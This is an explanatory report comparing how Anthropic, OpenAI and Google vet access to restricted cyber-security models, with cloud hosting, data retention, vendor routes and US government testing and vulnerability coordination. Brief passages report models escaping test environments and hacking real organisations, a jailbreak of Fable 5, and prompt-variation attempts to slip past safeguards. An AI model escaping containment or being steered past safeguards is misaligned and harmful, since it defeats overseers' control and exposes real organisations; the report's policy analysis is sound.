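CodeMender also saves customers from having to write software that divides up a codebase, runs exploits safely and tests patches, and from maintaining it as models change. Clemens Viernickel, a product director at Google Cloud, argued that "the agent is better than the model by itself" in Constellation Research's *Google Cloud launches AI cybersecurity agent CodeMender*. This is plausible given what the Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic researchers found about harnesses, but Google's published scores do not separate the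 agent's contribution from the model's.

The drawback is dependence on one supplier. All the models in the CodeMender overview are Google's own, although in July Google promised to add other companies' models later in the year, and Google Cloud already hosts Claude for other uses. Viernickel, Google's product director, said that different models are best at different categories of vulnerability. If he is right, a customer who scans only with Gemini will miss flaws that a rival's model would have found, which is a reasonable argument for letting security teams use several developers' models.

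*Google bawi się w Departament Stanu* (2026), an opinion column in the Polish technology magazine iMagazine, objects that governments are handing a big technology company the keys to state infrastructure because they have no alternative. The worry is reasonable, but the metaphor is too strong for CodeMender as it works now. Patches are ordinary code changes that the customer's developers review and keep. CodeMender can import findings from other scanners and export its own as a CSV table, so a government that left would keep its results. It would lose its approval to use the cyber models and the reasoning that Google hosts, and would have to apply to another developer from the beginning.

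How much this matters depends on the customer. A hospital with two security staff would not build its own harness, so its realistic alternative to CodeMender is often no scanning. A bank or testing firm that already runs Claude and GPT models in its own software gains much less from a second harness, and would probably apply mainly for direct access to the cyber models.

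## Access through cloud platforms and security products

Many security teams get AI models through another company, either by using a cloud platform that hosts several developers' models or by buying a security product with a model built in. These companies already have to follow more than one developer's rules, which is a practical reason to connect the access programmes through them, but the programmes are still separate.

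### Linking a cloud account to an Anthropic approval

A company that buys Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft still applies to Anthropic for the Cyber Verification Program. Anthropic asks it to create a free Anthropic account, sign in to the Verification Portal and prove that it controls its cloud account:

| Cloud provider | What the company enters | How it proves control |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Web Services (AWS) | 12-digit account ID | Creates a verification role in the account |
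| Google Cloud | Project ID | Runs a command shown in the portal |
| Microsoft Azure | Subscription ID and directory ID | Deploys a Claude model, then runs the commands shown |

Only an administrator can take these steps, so completing them shows that the applicant has authority over the account. The company then completes the usual application and, once Anthropic approves it, turns on its tier for the linked accounts.

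A company can link up to ten AWS accounts or Google projects, and it can add an account or project after approval without a new application. Anthropic is stricter with its own products, where a company's Claude and Claude Console accounts each need a separate application. Anthropic can evidently attach one approval to several accounts once someone has proved that they belong to the same company.

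On the cloud platforms, access to Mythos starts about five business days after approval. Customers with a committed contract must also fill in a form and accept a private offer in the cloud provider's marketplace. On Google's Agent Platform, which hosts models from several developers, they must accept a safety addendum and switch on data sharing with Anthropic for each model and location they use.

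Some coding tools and other apps that run on Claude support the programme too. Their users ask the app's maker for an enrolment link and then apply to Anthropic, but they cannot get Specialized Access this way.

### Why Amazon Bedrock is behind

Amazon sells Claude through Claude Platform on AWS and through Amazon Bedrock, which hosts models from many developers. Anthropic processes the customer's data on Claude Platform on AWS, and AWS processes it on Bedrock, according to Anthropic's *API and data retention*. All three tiers are open to customers of Claude Platform on AWS. On Bedrock, only organisations with an exemption from data retention can join for now, because the programme requires human review of automated safety flags by default and Bedrock does not yet support it.

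Since 9 June, Anthropic has required every platform to keep prompts and outputs from Mythos-class models for 30 days, according to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. One reason is to catch people who send hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will get past the safeguards. Under the same policy, a small group of approved reviewers may read a conversation if automated systems flag it.

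In June, AWS told Bedrock customers that if they opted into retention, their data would leave AWS's security boundary. AWS's *Data retention* page now describes the setting for sharing content with a model's developer as a legacy option that no longer shares anything. The data stays inside AWS, and AWS staff carry out any human review. But the page lists only Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, two of the versions with public safeguards, as currently needing this review.

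This makes it harder to interpret Anthropic's statement that Bedrock lacks human review. Anthropic probably wants its own reviewers to be able to see what vetted users are doing, since it requires data sharing on Google's platform. Or it may just be waiting for AWS to extend its reviews beyond Fable. Either way, the model is not the obstacle, because AWS's *Claude Mythos 5* page lists a limited preview on Bedrock that launched on 9 June.

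Oddly, a company with an exemption from retention can use the programme through Bedrock, but one willing to let Anthropic's staff read its prompts cannot.

### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt Anthropic's newest models because its data retention rule conflicted with their privacy obligations, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. Anthropic plans to fix this with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards.

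Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes how the system will let customers keep their activity logs in their own cloud storage, under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems will analyse a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as stolen credentials or attempts to develop offensive cyber capabilities, and send any flags directly to the customer, whose staff will investigate. No Anthropic employee has to read the flagged material, so it no longer matters that Bedrock does not support such reviews.

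More than 100 customers helped design the system, including large American banks, many of which have strict rules about who may see client information. Customers can choose any combination of their own storage, their own keys and fully automated review. Anthropic does not charge for the system, but customers who store the logs pay their cloud provider for the space.

The obvious weakness of the design is that a warning about an organisation goes to that organisation. This should work well when a thief has stolen a bank's credentials, because the bank wants to know. It works less well in a five-person testing firm, where the person who receives the flag may have triggered it. Anthropic's announcement does not explain what happens if a customer ignores a serious flag. That is a good reason to be selective about which members of a cyber programme may use the system.

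Some Bedrock customers could also lose the exemption that lets them into the Cyber Verification Program before its replacement is ready. Anthropic wanted to make the safeguards broadly available in the autumn and promised eligible customers zero data retention on the Fable models until then. The safeguards were still not generally available on 2 December. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* gives 31 December 2026 as the end date for the zero-retention arrangement, after which AWS will keep all Fable traffic for up to 30 days for automated checks.

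OpenAI's Private Safety Processing addresses the same problem, but the two companies built their systems separately. A bank that wants both companies' models therefore has to assess and configure each system.

### One host, two permission systems

AWS has also hosted OpenAI's cyber models since August. OpenAI announced in *Daybreak models are now available on AWS* (2026) that approved customers could use both Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red through Bedrock. According to AWS's *Daybreak Red* page, customers first enrol with OpenAI and then work with their AWS account team to request access.

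On Bedrock, OpenAI gives each tier its own model identifier: `openai.gpt-daybreak-blue-5.6-sol` for Blue and `openai.gpt-5.6-cyber` for Red. OpenAI no longer does this on its own service. Both Bedrock identifiers are for GPT-5.6 models, so AWS customers cannot get GPT-6 Cyber through Bedrock.

The two developers' arrangements on Bedrock have little in common:

| | Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program | OpenAI's Daybreak Red |
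|---|---|---|
| Who approves the customer | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| How approval reaches the AWS account | The customer links the account in Anthropic's portal | The customer requests access through its AWS account team |
| How AWS customers use the permission | They turn on a tier for the account | They call a separate model identifier |
| Who can join through Bedrock | Organisations exempt from data retention | Customers enrolled with OpenAI |

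AWS also applies different retention rules. For most OpenAI models, it keeps only the traffic that a classifier flags, for up to 30 days, and checks it automatically. For Fable 5 and 5.1, it normally keeps all traffic for the same period, and its staff may read what the classifiers flag.

Login security differs too. In its setup guide for GPT-5.6-Cyber, AWS tells customers to generate a long-term API key, whereas Anthropic requires members of its two higher tiers to turn off API keys in Claude Console. The AWS instruction looks like standard text for any model on Bedrock, and customers could presumably choose a safer option. But it is a strange default for a model that OpenAI trained to develop exploits, and it suggests that AWS has no common security standard for restricted cyber models.

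AWS charges $13.75 per million input tokens and $82.50 per million output tokens for GPT-5.6-Cyber in Ohio, the only region the model page lists. At those rates, the example scan that costs $120 with Mythos 5.2 would cost $220 with GPT-5.6-Cyber.

A company with both approvals could run both developers' models from one AWS account and pay for them on one bill. AWS would know that the customer was the same, but neither developer considers the other's approval. The AWS account number could help, since it identifies the customer in a way that both developers can check. It would not be enough by itself, because a large company may have many AWS accounts, and controlling one does not show that the company is a competent or honest tester.

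### Serving customers with a restricted model

A security vendor raises a harder problem than a cloud platform does. The developer can vet the vendor, but the vendor may have thousands of customers the developer doesn't know.

Anthropic sorts what vendors provide to customers into three categories. In a managed service, the vendor's staff use Claude on code or systems that the customer owns or operates. The customer gets finished work, such as a report or a patch, and never prompts the model or sees its raw output. A constrained product is a tool, such as a code scanner, that the vendor builds and customers use, but they cannot direct the model or see its raw output. An unconstrained product is anything else that customers use, including a chatbot they can prompt.

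In early October, Anthropic accepted applications only for managed services. By 2 December it had opened applications for constrained products, but only for Defense Access and only with data retention switched on. It does not yet accept unconstrained products.

A vendor first needs approval for internal use and then applies separately for each service or product. It names a security contact and a company officer who takes responsibility, and accepts another contract, the Anthropic Cyber Defender Partner Addendum. Anthropic aims to review these applications in about a week. If a vendor serves customers without approval, Anthropic can remove it from the whole programme.

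OpenAI bars vendors from passing Daybreak on to their customers unless the vendors join its partner programme. Its *Daybreak Defense Network* page describes two kinds of partnership. In managed services, the partner's trained staff operate the model and the customer receives the outcome. In product integrations, the partner builds the model into a product that performs a limited task and returns selected outputs.

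Google bans sharing or selling Fairwind access and appears to make no such exception. Google DeepMind's page for the programme lists no partner route.

| How the customer is involved | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receives finished work from the vendor's staff | Open to applications | Through the partner programme | Unclear |
| Uses a product with limited outputs | Open for Defense Access, with data retention | Through the partner programme | No published route |
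| Prompts the model | Not yet available | Not offered | Forbidden |

Anthropic and OpenAI therefore use almost the same two categories under different names, which is probably the closest match between their programmes. A vendor could write one description of its service, explaining who operates the model and what the customer receives, and use most of it in both applications.

The companies differ more in which capabilities they allow in products. Anthropic limits constrained products to defensive work, while several of OpenAI's partners use its specialised cyber models to check whether a flaw is exploitable. Anthropic publishes what applicants should prepare and how long a review should take, whereas OpenAI asks vendors to submit a form and contacts those whose plans it considers a good fit.

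### How much a limited output protects

In August Anthropic defended such products by arguing that customers who receive only a patch or a security alert have much less chance to steer the model towards harm. The same argument applies to CodeMender.

The argument is sound but incomplete, because a patch shows a skilled reader where the flaw was, and anyone who has not yet installed it is still exposed. Security companies study patches for this reason. TrendAI, an OpenAI partner, uses the cyber models to turn research on known flaws and the changes made by patches into warnings for its customers. As with CodeMender, a dishonest customer could scan someone else's code, so the vendor still needs to check who its customers are and what they scan.

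The protection works best when the vendor can link each task to something the customer controls, such as its own cloud servers. It is weakest when a scanner accepts any code a user uploads.

### What the partner programmes have delivered

OpenAI opened its partner programme in June, letting participating companies use GPT-5.5 with trusted access in the products and services they sold (ITPro, *OpenAI expands Daybreak cyber program*). In August it let partners use its cyber models in their own products, managed services and client engagements (TechRadar, *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*). Partners do not pass their access to the model on to customers (UC Today, *OpenAI Expands Daybreak With GPT-5.6-Cyber as Autonomous Threats Grow*).

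The Defense Network page now features 16 vendors. CrowdStrike uses OpenAI's cyber models to assess risks in customers' cloud systems and suggest fixes. Sophos uses them to check whether an attacker could exploit a weakness, and an analyst reviews the proposed repair. Cloudflare combines OpenAI's analysis with data on live web traffic to decide which flaws are most urgent. Cisco is still validating Blue and Red in scanners that look for hidden threats in AI agents' add-ons.

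These are descriptions of features, and OpenAI gives no figures for how many customers use them or how many flaws they have fixed. The descriptions show that vendors have found uses for the models, but it is too early to tell how much safer the vendors' customers are.

Anthropic is moving more slowly than some summaries of its August announcement might suggest. On 21 August it said Mythos 5 was "coming soon" to security vendors' products, many of which already used the weaker Opus models. Six weeks later, according to its help page, applications for products were still not open, although some partners may have had separate arrangements.

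Mythos 5 became available on 21 August in Claude Security, Anthropic's own scanner. Customers on Enterprise plans can scan code they own and receive a list of flaws, each with a category, a severity rating, a confidence rating and a suggested fix. A person has to approve every patch. Customers get the results of a Mythos scan but no access to the model elsewhere. Anthropic's product therefore had the model before its partners' products did, which is a small example of why Axios had called the developers cybersecurity's "kingmakers" in June.

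Anthropic (2026) added more direct help on 8 October by launching the Critical Infrastructure Defense Program. It provides models, on-site engineers and threat research to defenders of operational technology, the computer systems that control physical equipment such as pumps and power stations. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers* that Anthropic had picked 11 firms for the programme. In the launch announcement, Anthropic conceded that Glasswing had found many vulnerabilities but had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

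For small defenders, access through a vendor may matter more than any direct programme. A hospital that already pays CrowdStrike or Sophos can benefit from a restricted model without filling in an application, buying hardware keys or hiring a red team. This partly addresses the IAPS researchers' concern about hospitals and water utilities, though only for those that can afford the product.

### Firms in more than one programme

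Escape, which sells automated penetration testing, announced its admission to OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber one day and to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program the next. Escape wrote that both programmes "solve the same problem", but OpenAI and Anthropic had vetted it separately for much the same work.

Escape also has a practical reason to want both approvals. Its testing product, Cascade, divides a job among several models, including open-weight models that need no approval, and picks the best one for each part. A company that works this way has to keep track of each developer's rules within a single job.

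The announcement is less clear about how Escape uses its access. Escape says the access is for internal research and engineering teams, but also that it "feeds" Cascade, which gives customers a working exploit with every finding. If Escape only uses Claude to study new kinds of flaws and improve its software, that is internal use. If Cascade calls Claude with reduced safeguards while testing a customer's systems, Anthropic's current rules require separate approval, and a constrained product can get only Defense Access. Escape appears to have joined before the October rules, and nothing in its post suggests it broke any rules. But any AI developer will find it hard to police the distinction between using a model for research that improves a product and running the model inside that product.

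Such announcements are marketing, and they resemble each other. Cycode, which sells software security tools, explains Anthropic's old rules in much the same terms as Escape. *Secure.com Joins Anthropic’s Cyber Verification Program* advertises the company's products and calls Anthropic's approval an independent verification rather than "a marketing badge". But it also says that approval doesn't prove one product is better than another, and that Anthropic publishes no official list of members. Companies that Anthropic rejected are unlikely to write posts about it.

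The developers' own partner lists provide better evidence of overlap. Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks were launch partners in Glasswing and also appear on OpenAI's Defense Network page, as does Cloudflare, an early Glasswing member. Amazon, another Glasswing launch partner, reports that its security teams use both Daybreak models. Individuals also apply to more than one programme. Liu, in *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*, describes applying to Anthropic's programme after enrolling in OpenAI's.

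None of these companies has published what each developer asked for, so it is unclear how much of the checking was identical. Escape's two approvals came close together, so duplicate vetting was probably a modest burden. Large vendors can assign staff to the paperwork, but the burden is likely to be heavier for a small firm with no published research. It also grows with each product, because Anthropic reviews every offering separately and OpenAI negotiates its own terms.

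## How governments take part in access decisions and vulnerability sharing

Governments can test a model's capabilities before its release, help decide who may use it, and coordinate repairs to the flaws it finds. The United States does all three, mainly under Executive Order 14409, which President Donald Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Its decisions also affect users abroad, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are American companies.

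### Testing models before release

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to develop a classified benchmark for AI models' cyber capabilities and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, decides which models qualify after consulting other officials, including the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian cyber defence agency.

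Developers do not have to take part. Those that do can ask whether a model in development is covered and, if it is, give the government access to it for up to 30 days. They can also work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who get the model early. The order does not authorise a mandatory licence or pre-approval for releasing a model.

The 30 days come before the developer releases the model to its trusted partners, so a bank in an early-access group would have to wait for the government's testers to finish. The law firm A&O Shearman says earlier drafts reportedly gave the government 90 days. Even 30 days is more than twice the 13-day head start that some defenders got with Google's Gemini 4 Carbon.

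Before the order, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, had voluntary testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the department added testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May. The order added a secret threshold and a government role in choosing early users.

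### The unpublished August framework

On 3 August the White House said it had finished the framework for these voluntary tests, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Officials went through it with AI companies the next day. They still had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

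Most of what outsiders know comes from unnamed people who spoke to reporters, mainly for Axios' *Scoop* (2026) and Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026). The table compares their accounts with the order.

| | Executive order, June | Framework, as reported in August |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Any above a classified threshold of cyber capability | Closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks |
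| Who assesses them | The NSA director decides which models are covered | Officials from several agencies review the models |
| Timing | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | The same period, with models as close to launch as possible |
| Protection of the model | Rules on confidentiality, security and insider risk | High-security storage, detailed access logs, limits on employees' access |
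| Trusted partners | Developers and the government choose them together | Unclear who qualifies |

Nobody has clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk", so a developer may not know whether its model is covered until it asks. The limits on employees' access are also unclear. Nolan thinks they may apply to the developer's own staff, who would then have to stop using their newest model during the review.

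The framework leaves out open-weight models, although criminals can run them without the developer's permission. Some makers of open models are unhappy about this because they fear customers will prefer closed models that look government-approved. Testing open models would still be useful, since officials could at least warn defenders what attackers would soon have.

It is unclear how far the companies have committed. Nolan reports that those at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, but Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the White House announced no agreements. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. According to Politico, as cited by Campus Technology, they asked to keep running A/B tests (comparisons between versions of a model) without government interference, and the White House accepted.

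Keeping the benchmark secret makes sense because detailed tests of hacking ability could help attackers improve their own systems. That reason does not apply to the rest of the framework, and the order classifies only the benchmarking process. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI policy non-profit, objected: "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work." A White House official told Axios that the government does not have to broadcast something to everyone just because it is unclassified.

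### What follows from a test result

If a model crosses the threshold, the NSA director can designate it as covered, and the developer can then offer it for review. The order gives officials no power to delay or block the model's release. The White House has not disclosed what it might do if a model proved especially dangerous, according to the CADE Project's *White House finalises voluntary AI hacking tests for frontier models*.

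The government has other powers, however, and it used one ten days after Trump signed the order. After the discovery of a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards, it imposed export controls in June that made Anthropic disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5. When it began to ease the controls, it first let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, GovConWire reports.

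OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone in June. At the government's request, it started with a small group of partners instead and told the government who they were. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, describes this as formalising government approval of public releases.

That is slightly overstated, because OpenAI agreed to a request that the order did not require it to accept. But OpenAI had just seen a rival disable two models, which gave it a strong reason to agree. Campus Technology points out that federal contracts, research funding and classified work give officials further leverage.

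Developers have no published way to appeal a decision. The order states that it creates no legally enforceable rights against the government. On 3 August, five Democratic senators asked the administration how it would classify models as national security risks, whether independent experts would take part, and how developers could appeal. They asked for an unclassified answer within 30 days.

### Guidance on running the tests

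In October CISA, the NSA and a Commerce Department AI centre published voluntary guidance on securing the environments used to test AI models. Over the summer, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had escaped such environments and hacked real organisations. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, reports that the agencies called for stronger technical controls, independent auditors and rules for when to shut a test down. The agencies also want security teams to assess the harness, the host machine and the network as well as the model.

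As Johnson describes it, the guidance covers developers' own tests, not how they vet customers. Much of it would still suit a penetration-testing firm, whose AI agents run with reduced safeguards and, like a developer's test agent, can go outside the agreed scope.

The agencies also warn developers not to rely solely on AI systems to monitor other AI systems. Chris Painter, president of METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, told Congress that developers already rely almost entirely on AI for this monitoring, because people cannot read so much data. The access programmes have the same problem. For customers with zero data retention, OpenAI's Private Safety Processing has to look for misuse without stored prompts and answers that staff could read later.

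### Choosing trusted partners

Under the order, trusted partners are meant to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The order does not define who they are or mention Glasswing, Daybreak or any other company programme. A firm that OpenAI has approved for Daybreak Red therefore cannot assume that it is a trusted partner, or vice versa.

By September, many companies wanted the status. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* called it possibly "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America", although nobody outside the administration knew how the whitelist worked.

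The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that nobody can properly judge who is eligible without published criteria. It proposes that NIST write criteria based on the functions an organisation performs. It also objects that the NSA director both sets the threshold and decides which models cross it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. It recommends that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models, and that government agencies keep the final decision.

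An extra assessor would take time and money, but the centres already have secure facilities and don't depend on AI developers for funding. The proposal for published criteria would help the access programmes more, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could all check applicants against the same public list. A better assessment of a model wouldn't help them judge the people who want to use it.

CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (July 2026) makes the most far-reaching claim about the government's role. Two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration was dictating which organisations could use the latest models. One of them said future rollouts of programmes like Glasswing and Daybreak would need explicit government approval for each partner. A White House official denied that the administration approves releases, saying that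 "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies".

Anthropic's October rules fall between these two accounts. The US government helps review every new application for Specialized Access, the top tier. Anthropic describes no such review for Defense Access or Red Team Access, although both include the same Mythos models. Officials could be vetting those applicants without saying so, but CNBC's sources were more likely describing a plan that the government later narrowed or never fully carried out.

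### Reviews with the government, and public bodies as applicants

Anthropic warns that Specialized Access reviews take longer than those for Red Team Access. It does not name the government agencies that take part or explain who decides if they disagree with Anthropic. A rejected applicant may therefore not know whether sending Anthropic better evidence would help, or whether a government official objected for a reason that no certificate could resolve.

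The joint review also complicates mutual recognition. If OpenAI accepted Anthropic's approval of a firm that tests power grids, it would be relying partly on a government judgement about giving that firm Anthropic's models. It would have to ask whether officials were equally comfortable with the firm using GPT-6 Cyber. However, the government has helped review some of Anthropic's applicants and has seen OpenAI's list of early GPT-5.6 partners, so it may know more than either company about the overlap between the programmes.

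Government bodies can also apply to use the models. A government team applies to Anthropic through the same portal as a company and chooses business verification. Google gives governments and national cyber authorities priority in Fairwind but holds them to the same conditions as other members. OpenAI's addendum exempts government bodies from its indemnity clause if the law forbids them from accepting it.

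Three days after signing the order, Trump directed national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals", according to the Congressional Research Service. Anthropic is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. The two policies could conflict if the government wants a contractor to have access and Anthropic would rather refuse.

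The order has a more modest provision for small defenders. CISA must help state and local authorities and infrastructure operators get cybersecurity tools, including covered models "where appropriate". The order's examples are rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, which are similar to the groups the IAPS researchers worried about. But the provision relies on existing budgets, and the Congressional Research Service finds it unclear how agencies will pay for the expanded services. A hospital with no security staff would also need someone to run the model and install the fixes.

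### Governments outside the United States

NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly received access to Mythos Preview when Anthropic expanded Glasswing in June. If they are members, they moved into Specialized Access in October without needing new approval for the current models. A European agency that applies now must go through the review with the US government. Anthropic says it is working with the government to make more organisations eligible in the United States and abroad, which implies that some foreign applicants are currently ineligible.

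NATO's reported membership is a little surprising given Anthropic's caution about military customers. It suggests that Anthropic scrutinises such customers more closely but does not ban them, at least in the case of a large alliance that includes the United States.

Foreign governments might also want to become trusted partners under the executive order. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that it is unclear whether any would qualify. The European Union declined to comment, and the UK did not respond.

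The British defence think tank RUSI sees the executive order and the June export controls as parts of the same shift. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* notes that the US government can examine covered models before any other trusted partner, under a classified threshold. It describes a "quiet relocation of the question of who may access these models" away from open politics.

This is a fair criticism of the order, because allies cannot see the threshold or apply under published criteria. It applies less well to Anthropic's choices, since the June expansion of Glasswing took in organisations from many countries. The export controls then showed that those choices were of little use to a foreign member without the US government's consent.

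Shutting allies out could also backfire on the United States. The five senators warned that unpredictable restrictions might push businesses and governments towards Chinese or other foreign models. In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which largely matched Fable and GPT-5.6, according to CNBC. A government that cannot get Mythos therefore has alternatives, though matching ordinary models on general tests does not mean Kimi K3 can find flaws as well as the restricted models.

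### How Gold Eagle is meant to work

The order also created an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, a central body that collects reports of flaws and coordinates the response. The White House launched it on 14 July under the name Gold Eagle, about two weeks after the order's deadline. Under the order, it is supposed to:

1. coordinate scanning, so that several organisations do not search the same software without knowing about each other
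2. find vulnerabilities and check that they are real
3. decide which flaws are most urgent and coordinate the work of fixing them
4. coordinate the distribution of patches to the people who need them

For example, suppose security teams using Claude, GPT-6 Cyber and CodeMender find the same flaw in a popular compression library. Today the library's maintainer might receive three reports, written in different ways, and have to work out that they describe one bug. If the three teams reported to Gold Eagle, it could match the reports, check the flaw once and send the maintainer a single report. It could also tell hospitals and power companies that use the library to prepare for a patch.

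The clearinghouse includes the White House, CISA, the Treasury, the Defense Department, and open-source organisations and infrastructure operators that the government has not named, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). In July, SC Media expected Anthropic to join.

In August, CISA and the Treasury launched a Gold Eagle reporting tool. Jamison (2026), in *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*, says it is designed to identify duplicate reports and support validation. Both functions would save maintainers work. Anthropic's findings alone contained many duplicates, before any comparison with other developers' findings.

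One of CNBC's sources said that Gold Eagle would also put the White House in charge of deciding which companies could use new models. The order does not provide for this. It covers the clearinghouse and the selection of trusted partners in separate sections, and the source may have confused the two. Keeping them separate seems wise, because a company might hesitate to report an embarrassing flaw to a body that also controlled its access.

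### Doubts about the clearinghouse

Geller (2026) reports in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* that experts consider the government's promises for Gold Eagle overblown but think it could help organisations decide what to patch first.

Gold Eagle coordinates fixes but does not require companies to make them. This is a serious limit because the worst delays come after a flaw is confirmed, as with Glasswing's findings. Gold Eagle can spare volunteers from reading duplicate reports, but they still have to write the patches. If the clearinghouse also finds many new flaws, as it is meant to under the order, it could lengthen the backlog.

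Setting priorities is a more promising role for Gold Eagle. Claude tends to rate its findings as more severe than maintainers do, so a developer's rating is a poor guide to which flaws to fix first. Infrastructure operators know which software their pumps, payment systems and hospital equipment depend on. Gold Eagle could use that knowledge to rank a moderate flaw in a widely used component above a severe one in software that hardly anyone runs.

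When Gold Eagle launched, the administration had not specified which agency would run it from day to day, how it would protect sensitive data, or how it would fit with CISA's existing programmes. The United States already has the CVE catalogue and NIST's National Vulnerability Database, which raised the worry of duplicated work. The August tool partly addressed this worry, and its launch showed that CISA and the Treasury were leading at least that part of Gold Eagle. In July the Congressional Research Service noted that the Treasury had not specifically requested funds for the clearinghouse for the 2027 financial year.

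Data protection matters more for Gold Eagle than for the CVE catalogue, which mostly lists flaws that are already public. As a clearinghouse that coordinates repairs, Gold Eagle has to hold details of flaws nobody has fixed. The Congressional Research Service warns that keeping so much sensitive information in federal systems could attract attackers. Anyone who stole it would get a checked list of working ways into important software, ranked by urgency.

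The NSA's involvement raises a different problem, because the agency both helps defend American systems and gathers intelligence by breaking into foreign ones. Knowing about an unfixed flaw is useful for both. The order requires the NSA to help set up the clearinghouse and does not bar the agency from using a reported flaw before the patch is ready. A maintainer in Germany, or an AI developer with many European customers, might reasonably want a written rule on such use before sending Gold Eagle details of an unpatched flaw.

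## How the programmes compare for one penetration-testing firm

The table compares the rules Anthropic published on 2 December 2026, those OpenAI published on 30 November, and those Google DeepMind and Google Cloud had online in November. "Unpublished" means the developer has not publicly stated a rule.

| | Anthropic: Cyber Verification Program | OpenAI: Daybreak | Google: Fairwind |
|---|---|---|---|
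| What a tier changes | Safeguards only | Safeguards and choice of models | No published tiers; members can get cyber models with looser safeguards |
| Who may apply | Organisations; individuals for Defense Access only | Organisations; individuals for Blue only | Organisations that use Google Cloud |
| Proofs accepted | Identity and company details; published list of professional proofs for Red Team Access | Identity and company details; list of professional proofs unpublished | Background check; list of proofs unpublished |
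| Security controls | Phishing-resistant login for the two higher tiers, and for Defense Access from 15 December; controlled devices and staff checks for the two higher tiers | Hardware keys for individuals; phishing-resistant login for organisations; approved network addresses for GPT-6 Cyber | Phishing-resistant individual logins; tracking of staff use |
| User limits | None by default for Defense Access; 75 for Red Team Access; 25 for Specialized Access | Unpublished | Unpublished |
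| Data retention | Required, with an exemption for some internal use | Zero retention arranged separately; extra setup for GPT-6 Cyber | Up to seven days in CodeMender |
| Work for customers | Separate approval for each service or product | Partner programme; rule for client tests unclear | No sharing or selling of access; rule for client tests unpublished |
| Review time | Two days for Defense Access; two weeks for Red Team Access, now running late; no target for Specialized Access | Unpublished | Unpublished |
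| Switching on | Administrator assigns the tier to a workspace or role | Administrator enables it, then the user selects it for each request | In CodeMender, the user names a cyber model in the command |

Only Anthropic publishes enough information for a firm to plan ahead. With OpenAI or Google, a firm has to ask or apply to find out how many testers it can enrol, whether its accreditation helps and how long a decision will take.

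### An invented firm with three jobs

Suppose an ordinary penetration-testing firm has 90 testers and CREST accreditation. It buys AI services under a zero-data-retention contract because its clients don't want anyone else to store their code. One of its clients operates a power grid. Three administrators manage the firm's AI accounts and do no testing.

The firm wants to triage flaws in its own code, which means sorting a scanner's reports and confirming which are real. It also wants to write an exploit for a flaw in a client's web application. Finally, it wants to test the grid operator's defences, including the computers that control substations. Both clients have given written permission.

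| Job | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage its own code | Defense Access with Mythos 5.2. Allowed. | Blue with GPT-6 Sol, or Red if it needs an exploit. Allowed. | CodeMender with a general model, or Fairwind for a cyber model. Allowed. |
| Write an exploit for a client | Red Team Access with Mythos 5.2, plus approval for client work. Allowed, but not with zero retention. | Red with GPT-5.6-Cyber. May also need the partner programme. | Fairwind with a cyber model. Unclear whether client work is allowed. |
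| Test the grid operator | Specialized Access with Mythos 5.2, plus approval for client work. Allowed if the firm qualifies, but not with zero retention. | Red with GPT-5.6-Cyber. May also need the partner programme. | Fairwind with a cyber model. Unclear whether client work is allowed. |

### Triaging its own code

Anthropic treats security work on a firm's own code, products and infrastructure as internal use, which every tier covers. Defense Access is enough for triage and validation, and all 90 testers can have it. The firm can keep zero data retention only if Anthropic has exempted it from the data retention requirement for the Fable or Mythos models. An older contract may not include that exemption, because Anthropic began requiring retention for Mythos-class models in June.

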